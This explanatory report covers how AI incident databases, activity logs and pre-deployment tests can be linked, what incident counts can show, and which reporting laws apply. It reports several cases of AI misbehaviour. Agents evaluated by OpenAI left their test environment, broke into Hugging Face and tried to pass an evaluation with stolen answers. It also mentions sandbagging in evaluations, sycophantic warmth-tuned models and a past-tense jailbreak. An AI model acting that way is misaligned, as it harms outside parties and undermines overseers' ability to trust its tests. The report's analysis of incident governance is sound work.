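# AI incident databases, activity logs and their links to pre-deployment tests

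## What are incident records, activity logs and pre-deployment tests, and why link them?

Companies test AI systems before releasing them, but the systems sometimes still fail in use. Three kinds of record can help explain these failures. Pre-deployment tests are evaluations run before release. Activity logs are time-stamped records of what a system received, produced and did during use. Incident reports describe events in which a system caused or contributed to harm. Different organisations usually hold these records, in different formats and under different names for the same fault. Linking the records means matching their entries, so that someone reading about a failure can check whether a test covered it, what the result was, and what the system did in the minutes beforehand.

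### Who holds what

Pre-deployment tests include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that produce a score), red-teaming (people or programs attack the system to find ways to make it misbehave) and simulated use. The company that built the model (the developer) runs many of these tests, keeps the results and usually publishes some of them in a document called a system card or model card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to write, points out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations. They keep much of this information private.

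For a chatbot, the log is mostly the conversation and the model version. For an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a payment service, the tool calls often matter more than the text. Who holds the log depends on how the system reaches its users. A developer that runs its own chatbot has the full log. If another company (the deployer) builds the model into a product, the deployer may hold the record of tool calls while the developer sees only the text that passes through its servers. If the deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, the developer may have no record.

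Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, traced this information from the firms that host models to the firms that build applications, and then to users and the people the applications affect. They found that each group, including the companies, had only part of it, and that competition and privacy concerns made hosts reluctant to share theirs. Outsiders have the least, partly because labs usually cannot share real user conversations with independent researchers. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* attributes this to the conversations being private.

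Incident reports tend to start with somebody who was hurt or noticed something odd and complained to the company, a journalist, a court or a regulator. Public databases then collect whatever becomes public. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out 29 items for such a report. They include the date, the severity of the harm, the economic sector and the type of model. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

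Companies' automated monitors miss some incidents, so companies also depend on people to report them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A production incident is any fault in a live service, including faults that cause no harm. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

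The separation between tests and incidents is partly deliberate. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of alleged harms, and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to leave out benchmark failures and model errors that stay inside testing. This rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it means that a flaw a developer finds in testing and an injury it causes a year later are recorded in separate collections until someone connects them. Connecting them requires a linking key, which is an identifier or category, such as a model version or a type of failure, that appears in both collections.

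### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. This "evaluation gap", as they call it, is largely why it matters to link test results with incident records and activity logs. They give three reasons for the gap.

Many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to measure. For example, a model can score well on a multiple-choice test of reasoning by finding a shortcut to the right answer. Models can also do worse in an evaluation than they do elsewhere, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging.

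A benchmark score, even a sound one, also leaves out most of what determines behaviour in use, including who the users are and what they do with the answers. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. That may be a little strong, since a study that can count such errors is itself a kind of test. But the example does show that the usual benchmarks missed the increase in errors, and that nobody could have learned this from the benchmarks.

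The last reason is that nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose system will fail, because nobody can list all its uses. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

Rao, Keller and colleagues observe in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) adds that developers often pick test prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts help find the worst a system can do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will do it in ordinary use, though some newer methods aim to estimate this.

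*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three requirements for inferring from test results how a system will behave in deployment. The sample has to be large enough to separate a real difference from noise. The test inputs have to represent the inputs that the system will meet in use. And a pass has to reflect some general property of the system, so that it still holds for inputs outside the test. A developer can work out the sample size before release, but checking whether the test inputs resemble real ones takes a record of real inputs, which an activity log contains.

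### Four questions for linked records

Once someone has matched the records, they can try to answer four questions about a failure:

1. Was this failure tested for?
2. Did the test give the right warning?
3. Did the safeguard added afterwards work?
4. Which test results deserve trust next time?

Answering the first question requires an incident report, a list of the tests, and an agreed way of naming the failure. If the answer is no, the developer has learned that a test is missing.

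It is harder to tell whether a test gave the right warning, because tests can be wrong in two ways. A test can pass a system that later does harm, and incident reports will reveal some of these cases. A test can also predict a failure that never happens in use. Incident reports don't record these false alarms, so only logs can reveal them, by covering a great deal of use in which the failure could have happened but did not. If the developer adds a safeguard after the warning and no failure follows, the result looks just like a false alarm unless the records include the safeguard and the date it was added.

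Judging the safeguard requires the same dates, to compare how often the failure occurred before and after it was introduced, relative to the amount of use in each period. A fall in complaints is weak evidence that the safeguard works, since people may have stopped complaining or stopped using the product. Deciding whether to trust a type of test takes longest. One matched case can make a test look better or worse than it is, so a developer or regulator needs many cases, including ones where nothing went wrong, to decide whether that type of test should carry weight in the next release decision.

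In *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop already called for monitoring that combines information on how companies integrate models, how people use the applications, and what incidents and impacts follow. All of that information comes from after release. Adding test results from before release would make it possible to evaluate the tests too.

### An invented example

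The following case is invented, numbers included.

Before releasing a model that can act as an agent, a developer tests it on 400 simulated payment tasks. In 40 of them, the payment tool times out without confirming whether the money has moved. In 3 of those, the agent charges the customer again without checking whether the first charge went through. The developer files this as a minor fault because the simulated payment tool rejects duplicate charges.

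A property company then uses the agent to collect rent, with a payment tool that accepts duplicate charges. The activity log for one morning shows the agent calling the tool to charge a tenant €900, getting no confirmation within thirty seconds, and trying again until four charges have gone through. Some weeks later, a local newspaper reports that the company's "AI assistant" took €3,600 from a tenant who owed €900, and that the tenant missed a loan payment as a result.

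A person with only the test result knows that the agent sometimes charges twice, but has no particular reason to expect harm. A person with only the log knows the sequence of events to the second, but can't tell whether the double charge is a known fault or a fluke, and the log doesn't record the missed loan payment. The newspaper's readers know about the harm, but not which model was involved or what caused it.

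Together, the records explain most of what happened. The developer had tested for this failure and correctly predicted what the agent would do, but underestimated how much it would matter because the configuration changed between the test and the incident. A configuration is the exact model version together with its system prompt (the deployer's standing instruction to the model), tools, permissions and safeguards. The obvious fix is a payment tool that rejects duplicates, and the company's later logs can show whether it worked. The developer has learned to be careful about calling a fault minor when it is minor only because of a tool that customers may not have.

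### Naming and counting the events

The tenant's case is an incident because the system contributed to actual harm. If a clerk at another tenant's bank noticed a second charge and blocked it, that would be a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. Here the hazard is the combination of an agent that repeats payments and a tool that lets it. A vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attacker could exploit or a chance event could trigger, such as the missing check for duplicate payments.

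Published definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards". Atherton and McGregor count "near harm" as an incident and class hazards and vulnerabilities separately as "issues". The charge that the clerk blocked is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident in the AI Incident Database. Reporting laws mostly use even narrower terms, tied to serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven design choices, one of which is how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it.

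Atherton and McGregor also require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm; if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. Under this rule, the bank clerk's intervention goes into the database and a payment tool's automatic rejection stays out. The rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked, but an investigator checking whether a repair worked wants to see those cases, and they will be recorded only in the logs, if at all.

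Counting involves two more terms, which the rent example can also illustrate. Suppose the property company's logs cover 50,000 payments over a few months, 2,000 of which timed out, and the agent charged again after 140 of those time-outs.

The numerator is the number of times a failure occurred, which is 140 in this example. A public database would have only one entry, because only one tenant went to a newspaper.

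Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, and it is the denominator of the failure rate. Here it is the 2,000 time-outs, because the agent had no reason to charge again when the first charge went through normally.

The choice of denominator changes the verdict on the test. Per time-out, the agent failed 7.5% of the time in the simulation (3 in 40) and 7% of the time in use (140 in 2,000), which looks like an excellent forecast. Per payment, the figures are 0.75% and 0.28%, and the test seems to have overstated the problem nearly threefold. The agent behaved much the same in both; the simulation just had more time-outs in it. (The excellent forecast also owes something to luck. With 3 failures in 40 tries, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to about 20%.)

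Incident reports don't allow such a comparison because they don't show how much the systems were used. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible denominator and account for gaps in coverage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which gathers public reports of failures by AI agents, similarly cautions that selected disclosures can suggest what to test but are not rates of failure in deployment. Calculating a rate also requires counting the uneventful runs, which are recorded in the developer's or deployer's logs.

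## What do AI incident databases record, and what can their counts show?

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it. Most entries come from news stories. Developers and researchers use the databases to look up past failures, which is a sound use. Journalists and policymakers also cite them as evidence that some kind of harm is growing. That inference is usually unsound, because the number of entries depends on much more than the amount of harm.

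### Five databases

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a report, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor then decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a real part. To decide this, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Atherton and McGregor stress that the editors record allegations and don't judge whether they are true. In September 2026, the project's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident numbers up to 1697 and report numbers up to 7977, which gives a rough idea of the database's size.

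The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The OECD gives no running total, and its figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day conflict, with around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

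AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent, manually curated public-interest project. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers sudden disruptions or crises that become public and cause or could cause harm. It also covers controversies, so an entry need not involve an injured person. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison, listed start and end dates for AIID entries but only a year for AIAAIC entries, which is too imprecise for studying monthly trends.

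According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes 1,600 incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label them by risk, cause and severity. The tracker adds no events of its own, so finding the same trend in both sources is not independent confirmation.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) is the newest and narrowest of the five. Its 487 records, which became public between 2022 and early September 2026, concern AI agents and similar systems. It excludes deepfakes and studies of biased outputs but includes vulnerabilities and laboratory demonstrations that caused no harm. Only 184 of its records involve actual harm, so most are not incidents in the sense used here.

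| Database | What one entry stands for | Who merges duplicates | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | One event or connected episode, with every report about it | Editors | Editors, plus outside teams for some taxonomies |
| AIM | One cluster of news articles | A language model | Language models |
| AIAAIC | One incident or controversy | Curators | Curators |
| MIT tracker | One AIID incident | The AIID's editors | A language model |
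| AIR | One disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | A curator | A curator, with a second person checking |

### What counts as one

In the AIID, a lawsuit or an official inquiry into a known event becomes another report under the existing incident. If the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons in another event, editors can file that event as a "variant" of the existing incident.

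AIM's software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing summaries, using a language model to check for a match. But AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as separate events. Coverage of lawsuits and verdicts tends to appear months later, so the four-day limit creates duplicates.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIM for cases in the United States involving chatbots and self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, they had three individual cases.

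AIR's team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and academic papers, and collected 602 candidate records. Software proposed links between candidates that shared an identifier, a quotation, a vendor and date, or a similar title. The curator reviewed every proposed link and merged the duplicates by hand, which removed 115 candidates and left 487 records. The team also set aside 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source for them.

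Conversely, one entry can stand for many harms. AIR gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it had. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful chatbot conversations lay behind the matching AIID entries. The estimate rose from two conversations behind two entries for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 behind 12 entries for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from two broad reports, one of which was an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

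Some harms don't divide naturally into separate incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. It is also unclear when the algorithm began to play a part, or when the harm ended, because authorities took many of the children into care.

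### Labels for causes and labels for harms

A taxonomy is a fixed set of labels that lets people search and compare incidents. Some taxonomies cover why an incident happened. With the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), an annotator records what the system was for, what technique it used and what technical fault caused the failure. The annotator marks each answer as known or potential, since news stories rarely reveal the fault. The MIT causal taxonomy is coarser and records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and at what stage of the system's life the cause arose.

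Other taxonomies classify the harm that resulted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The MIT domain taxonomy has seven broad categories, such as discrimination and malicious use, and 24 narrower ones.

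One incident can correctly carry labels from all of these. In the invented case of the agent that charged a tenant four times for one month's rent, the harm is financial loss under the CSET scheme. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, an AI caused the harm unintentionally and after deployment. AIR's curator also uses a list of agent security risks from the non-profit OWASP, under which the case would probably count as tool misuse, because the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its permissions. A victim's lawyer would care about the CSET label, and a test designer about the OWASP one. An incident can also fit several labels within a single taxonomy, and 350 of AIR's records carry more than one OWASP code.

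Sidhu and colleagues note that several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine who must report what. Keeping a taxonomy meaningful over time is harder. For example, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

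Labelling by hand is slow. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *CSETv1_Annotator-1* describes a process in which two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review. When the AIID had just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels. Language models can label the rest, but someone has to check the quality of their labels.

The usual yardstick is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters agree after allowing for luck. The allowance matters: two people who each call nine incidents in ten "minor" would agree on 82% of them without reading a word. The formula is

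κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently labelled 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity, measured by a kappa that penalises big disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31. On all five taxonomies, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the experts' consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other. However, the team had revised the model's instructions using the same 10 incidents, so it might do worse on new ones. The experts' low agreement on severity is the bigger worry, because it makes a chart of incidents by severity less trustworthy whoever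 does the labelling.

### Why a count is not a rate

Roughly speaking,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that somebody records

Suppose use of a product triples, each use becomes half as likely to do harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. Recorded incidents triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each use is safer. The count would also triple if use and reporting stayed the same and each use became three times as likely to do harm, so the count alone can't show which of these happened.

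The share of incidents that somebody records is the hardest term to estimate. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The share also depends on a handful of volunteers and staff. The AIID's *About* page lists 902 new incidents under its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and 93 under the next named contributor, so the count would probably fall if Atherton took a year off.

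Reporting delays distort incident counts for the most recent months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average gap of 170 days between an autonomous-vehicle incident and the reports of it in the AIID. For deepfakes since 2021, the median gap was one day. A chart that didn't correct for these delays would make self-driving cars seem to have recently become safer, and deepfakes seem worse by comparison.

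Press coverage can also prompt more coverage. Abraham and colleagues report that in 2026 the AIID claimed in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, attributing the claim to a "study". A story like that may well lead other journalists to look for cases, which then enter the database.

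Using percentages instead of counts doesn't solve this problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. This is a reasonable way to study attention, but a theme's share can fall while the harm grows if another theme grows faster. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, and that systems for generating images, video and voices now account for around half of all incidents. The growth in incidents involving these systems could explain the fall even if no system became more reliable.

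### A check against California's crash data

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their total mileage every year. Fairly complete records like these are rare in this field. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the AI Incident Database (AIID) and presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

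The team borrowed its method from public health, where officials with patchy data often identify only which phase an epidemic is in. It defined six phases for AI harms: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. ("Endemic" means the harm has settled at a steady level.) The team applied the same statistical rules to monthly AIID incidents and DMV collisions, then checked how often the rules placed both series in the same phase.

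The phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The monthly numbers barely moved together either. Their correlation was 0.12, and allowing for a lag of up to six months raised it to only 0.20. The team's software found three turning points in the AIID series and five in the DMV series, with two in common. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. Even if all 11 extra months were disagreements, the match would rise only to about 18%.)

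Some of the mismatch between the AIID and DMV series was unavoidable. In 46 of the months, the AIID had no autonomous-vehicle incidents, which put it in a phase the DMV series could never be in, because companies reported a collision every month. In the other 39 months, the two agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. They also cover slightly different events, since the AIID series includes Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents from outside California. The study therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the press misses, but it shows that someone with only the AIID could not have worked out how collisions in California were changing, even though crashes on public roads are easier to notice than most AI failures.

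Dividing incident counts by miles driven can reveal a different trend. The number of AIID incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a decline in risk hidden by growing use. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that the cars became safer.

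Abraham and colleagues also argue that expert readers can find information in the AIID that the statistics miss. From the reports, they identified the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in 2016, the appearance of its rival Cruise in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. I would find this more convincing if the readers hadn't already known the industry's history.

 The nearest turning points in the DMV series came in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is approximate too.

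Nobody has a measure of deepfake use comparable to mileage, so the team used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in. With that adjustment, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The finding held under every change they made to the model's settings. But popularity among programmers is a rough guide to how many deepfakes people make, and changing the settings can't test how accurate it is.

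### How a few websites move AIR's harm share

AIR's figures depend on its sources, even after careful merging and human labelling. Its main population is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Somebody suffered actual harm in 81 of them (24%). Because the records depend on what the sources cover, this doesn't show that a quarter of all agent failures hurt someone.

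The standard 95% interval around that figure is 20–29%, but it assumes the records are independent, and they arrive in batches from the same websites. AIR therefore resampled whole websites 10,000 times. Each time, it drew sites at random with replacement, kept all the records from each site drawn, and recalculated the harm share. This widened the interval to 15–38%.

They also recalculated the share of records involving actual harm with some sites left out. The largest source, a security-research site called Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved actual harm. Without it the share is 31%. The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records, only 14 of them harmful, and without those the share is 40%. None of these figures is the true share, because they mostly reflect how much security researchers publish. If a researcher stopped blogging about flaws, agents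 would look more harmful.

The same effect can create a convincing false pattern. In the main population, 8% of records about simple assistants involved harm, against 54% for fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers found and reported, while more than half of the autonomous ones are real attacks or spontaneous failures. Reweighting the full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of record types gave shares of 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous systems. The original gap is therefore not evidence that autonomy is dangerous, but the reweighted shares don't show that it is harmless either, because they describe only events that became public.

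In AIR, the second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so nobody has measured how often two people would independently agree. AIR's authors also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

### What the databases can support

These limits matter little to a developer who is about to give an agent access to a payment system and wants to know how such agents have failed before. One well-documented case shows that a failure can happen, regardless of how often such agents are used. Test designers can also use cases to find gaps in their tests, as AIR did with a benchmark called InjecAgent. The databases can give early warning of a new kind of harm, though an empty search result means only that nobody has recorded one.

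Counts can also serve as lower bounds. Mengesha and colleagues reason that the true amount of harm can't be smaller than the amount on record, but that holds only if the recorded harms are real and distinct. In their chatbot example, the AIID entries for 2025 implied at least 10,014 harms, whereas their hand-checked AIM entries contained four. The higher figure is a weak lower bound because it rests on a language model's reading of two broad news reports.

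Their framework is mainly a way of asking narrower questions. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, partial sources if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives up and says so. Otherwise the two trends place the harm in one of four categories:

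- **Escalating:** harm per unit of exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per unit of exposure is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per unit of exposure is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per unit of exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

Comparing counts from two periods cancels out a constant reporting bias. If journalists report one harm in fifty in both years, the ratio between the two counts is still right. The ratio becomes wrong if the share of harms reported changes, as it may well do after a widely publicised lawsuit.

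In the worked example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when users in the United States sought support. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%, so the verdict was "mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty, their model gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

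The incident databases had almost no influence on this result. The analysts derived the fall in the rate from OpenAI's published figures on how successive models handled difficult conversations about self-harm, and applied those figures to every chatbot on the market. They had to assume that a developer's own evaluation describes ordinary use, including use of its competitors' products. Researchers could test that assumption with activity logs, but not with the news stories collected in incident databases.

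The method fails more often for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. They reached a conclusion about voice-clone fraud only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator, although they needed the number of people the fraudsters had targeted.

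## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Public databases depend on what journalists, researchers and victims publish. A law can require developers to report failures that only they know about, and can set a deadline. Existing reporting duties for AI are recent and narrow. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Three US states have since passed their own mandates, two of which take effect in 2027. In October 2026 the White House told developers that they must disclose incidents but named no penalty.

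Most of these rules require a report only when an incident causes death, serious injury or very large damage. The invented case in which a payment agent overcharged a tenant by €2,700 would almost certainly not have to be reported under any of them.

### The duties in force or scheduled

| Duty | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Probably 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | A first report, which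 may be incomplete; the provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Now, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | A "serious incident", defined as above | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
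| California, SB 53 | Now | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or another appropriate authority in the urgent cases | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Start of 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State government | Little more than the date and a brief summary |

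Article 73 applies to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as fields with stand-alone high-risk systems. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps anyone comparing the failure with earlier tests, because a hasty repair can destroy the configuration that failed.

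The Act covers harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Under the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, an indirect causal link is enough, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes. So a provider could not avoid reporting just because a person acted on the system's output before the harm occurred. The draft sets a higher threshold for fundamental rights, where only large-scale infringements count, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

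The EU moved the start dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and they do not apply to systems already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them. It is less certain whether the date for Article 73 moved, because Orrick describes a delay to high-risk obligations in general and gives no separate date for incident reports, and Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements on how companies build such systems. Providers may want to check the consolidated text.

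The amendments also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, now alone oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company would therefore report incidents involving its hiring tool to the AI Office if it built the tool on its own model, or to a national authority if it used somebody else's.

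Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the code and the reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Next Web reported that the maximum fine was 3% of global turnover and that the unit had 36 people.

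California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition in full. In short, they are:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. deaths or physical injuries that result from a developer losing control of a frontier model
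4. a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

In a summary, the California Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential incident reports. Large developers also send Cal OES a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and Cal OES publishes only an anonymised annual summary. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million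 per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that the law counts as a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, tied to 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amendments replaced it with California's. Illinois's SB 315 also copied California's definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists a 72-hour reporting deadline and a start date at the beginning of 2027 for both New York and Illinois.

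### Realised harm and events before harm

These laws differ mainly in whether an incident must already have harmed someone to be reportable. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm. California's requires it in three of its four categories, and the fourth, which covers deception, can apply before anyone is harmed.

A law that requires reporting only after harm occurs is easier to apply, because companies and officials can usually agree on whether someone died. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a government will generally hear about mass casualties without a reporting law. It would not hear about failures that somebody caught in time or that happened to do little damage. Those failures are also more useful for checking pre-deployment tests, since they are likely to be more numerous and come before serious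 harm.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the EU's Code of Practice mentions them three times. Companies that sign the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. They don't have to report each one, so the information stays with the developer.

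### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally for their hacking abilities left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach by an autonomous agent on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI also notified the AI Office. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the breach to be below SB 53's threshold.

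Arnold and Llerena had worked through the definition in July and found this arguably right. The breach didn't kill or injure anyone, so only the category about deception could apply, and the breach had to meet all three of its requirements.

The agents may have used deception, since they tried to pass an evaluation with stolen answers. But public accounts did not reveal whether they hid what they were doing, and one could also say that they just used every means available. The requirement that the behaviour arise outside an evaluation designed to elicit it looks easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to draw out hacking skills on a set task and presumably did not intend an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet is a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, since a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths.

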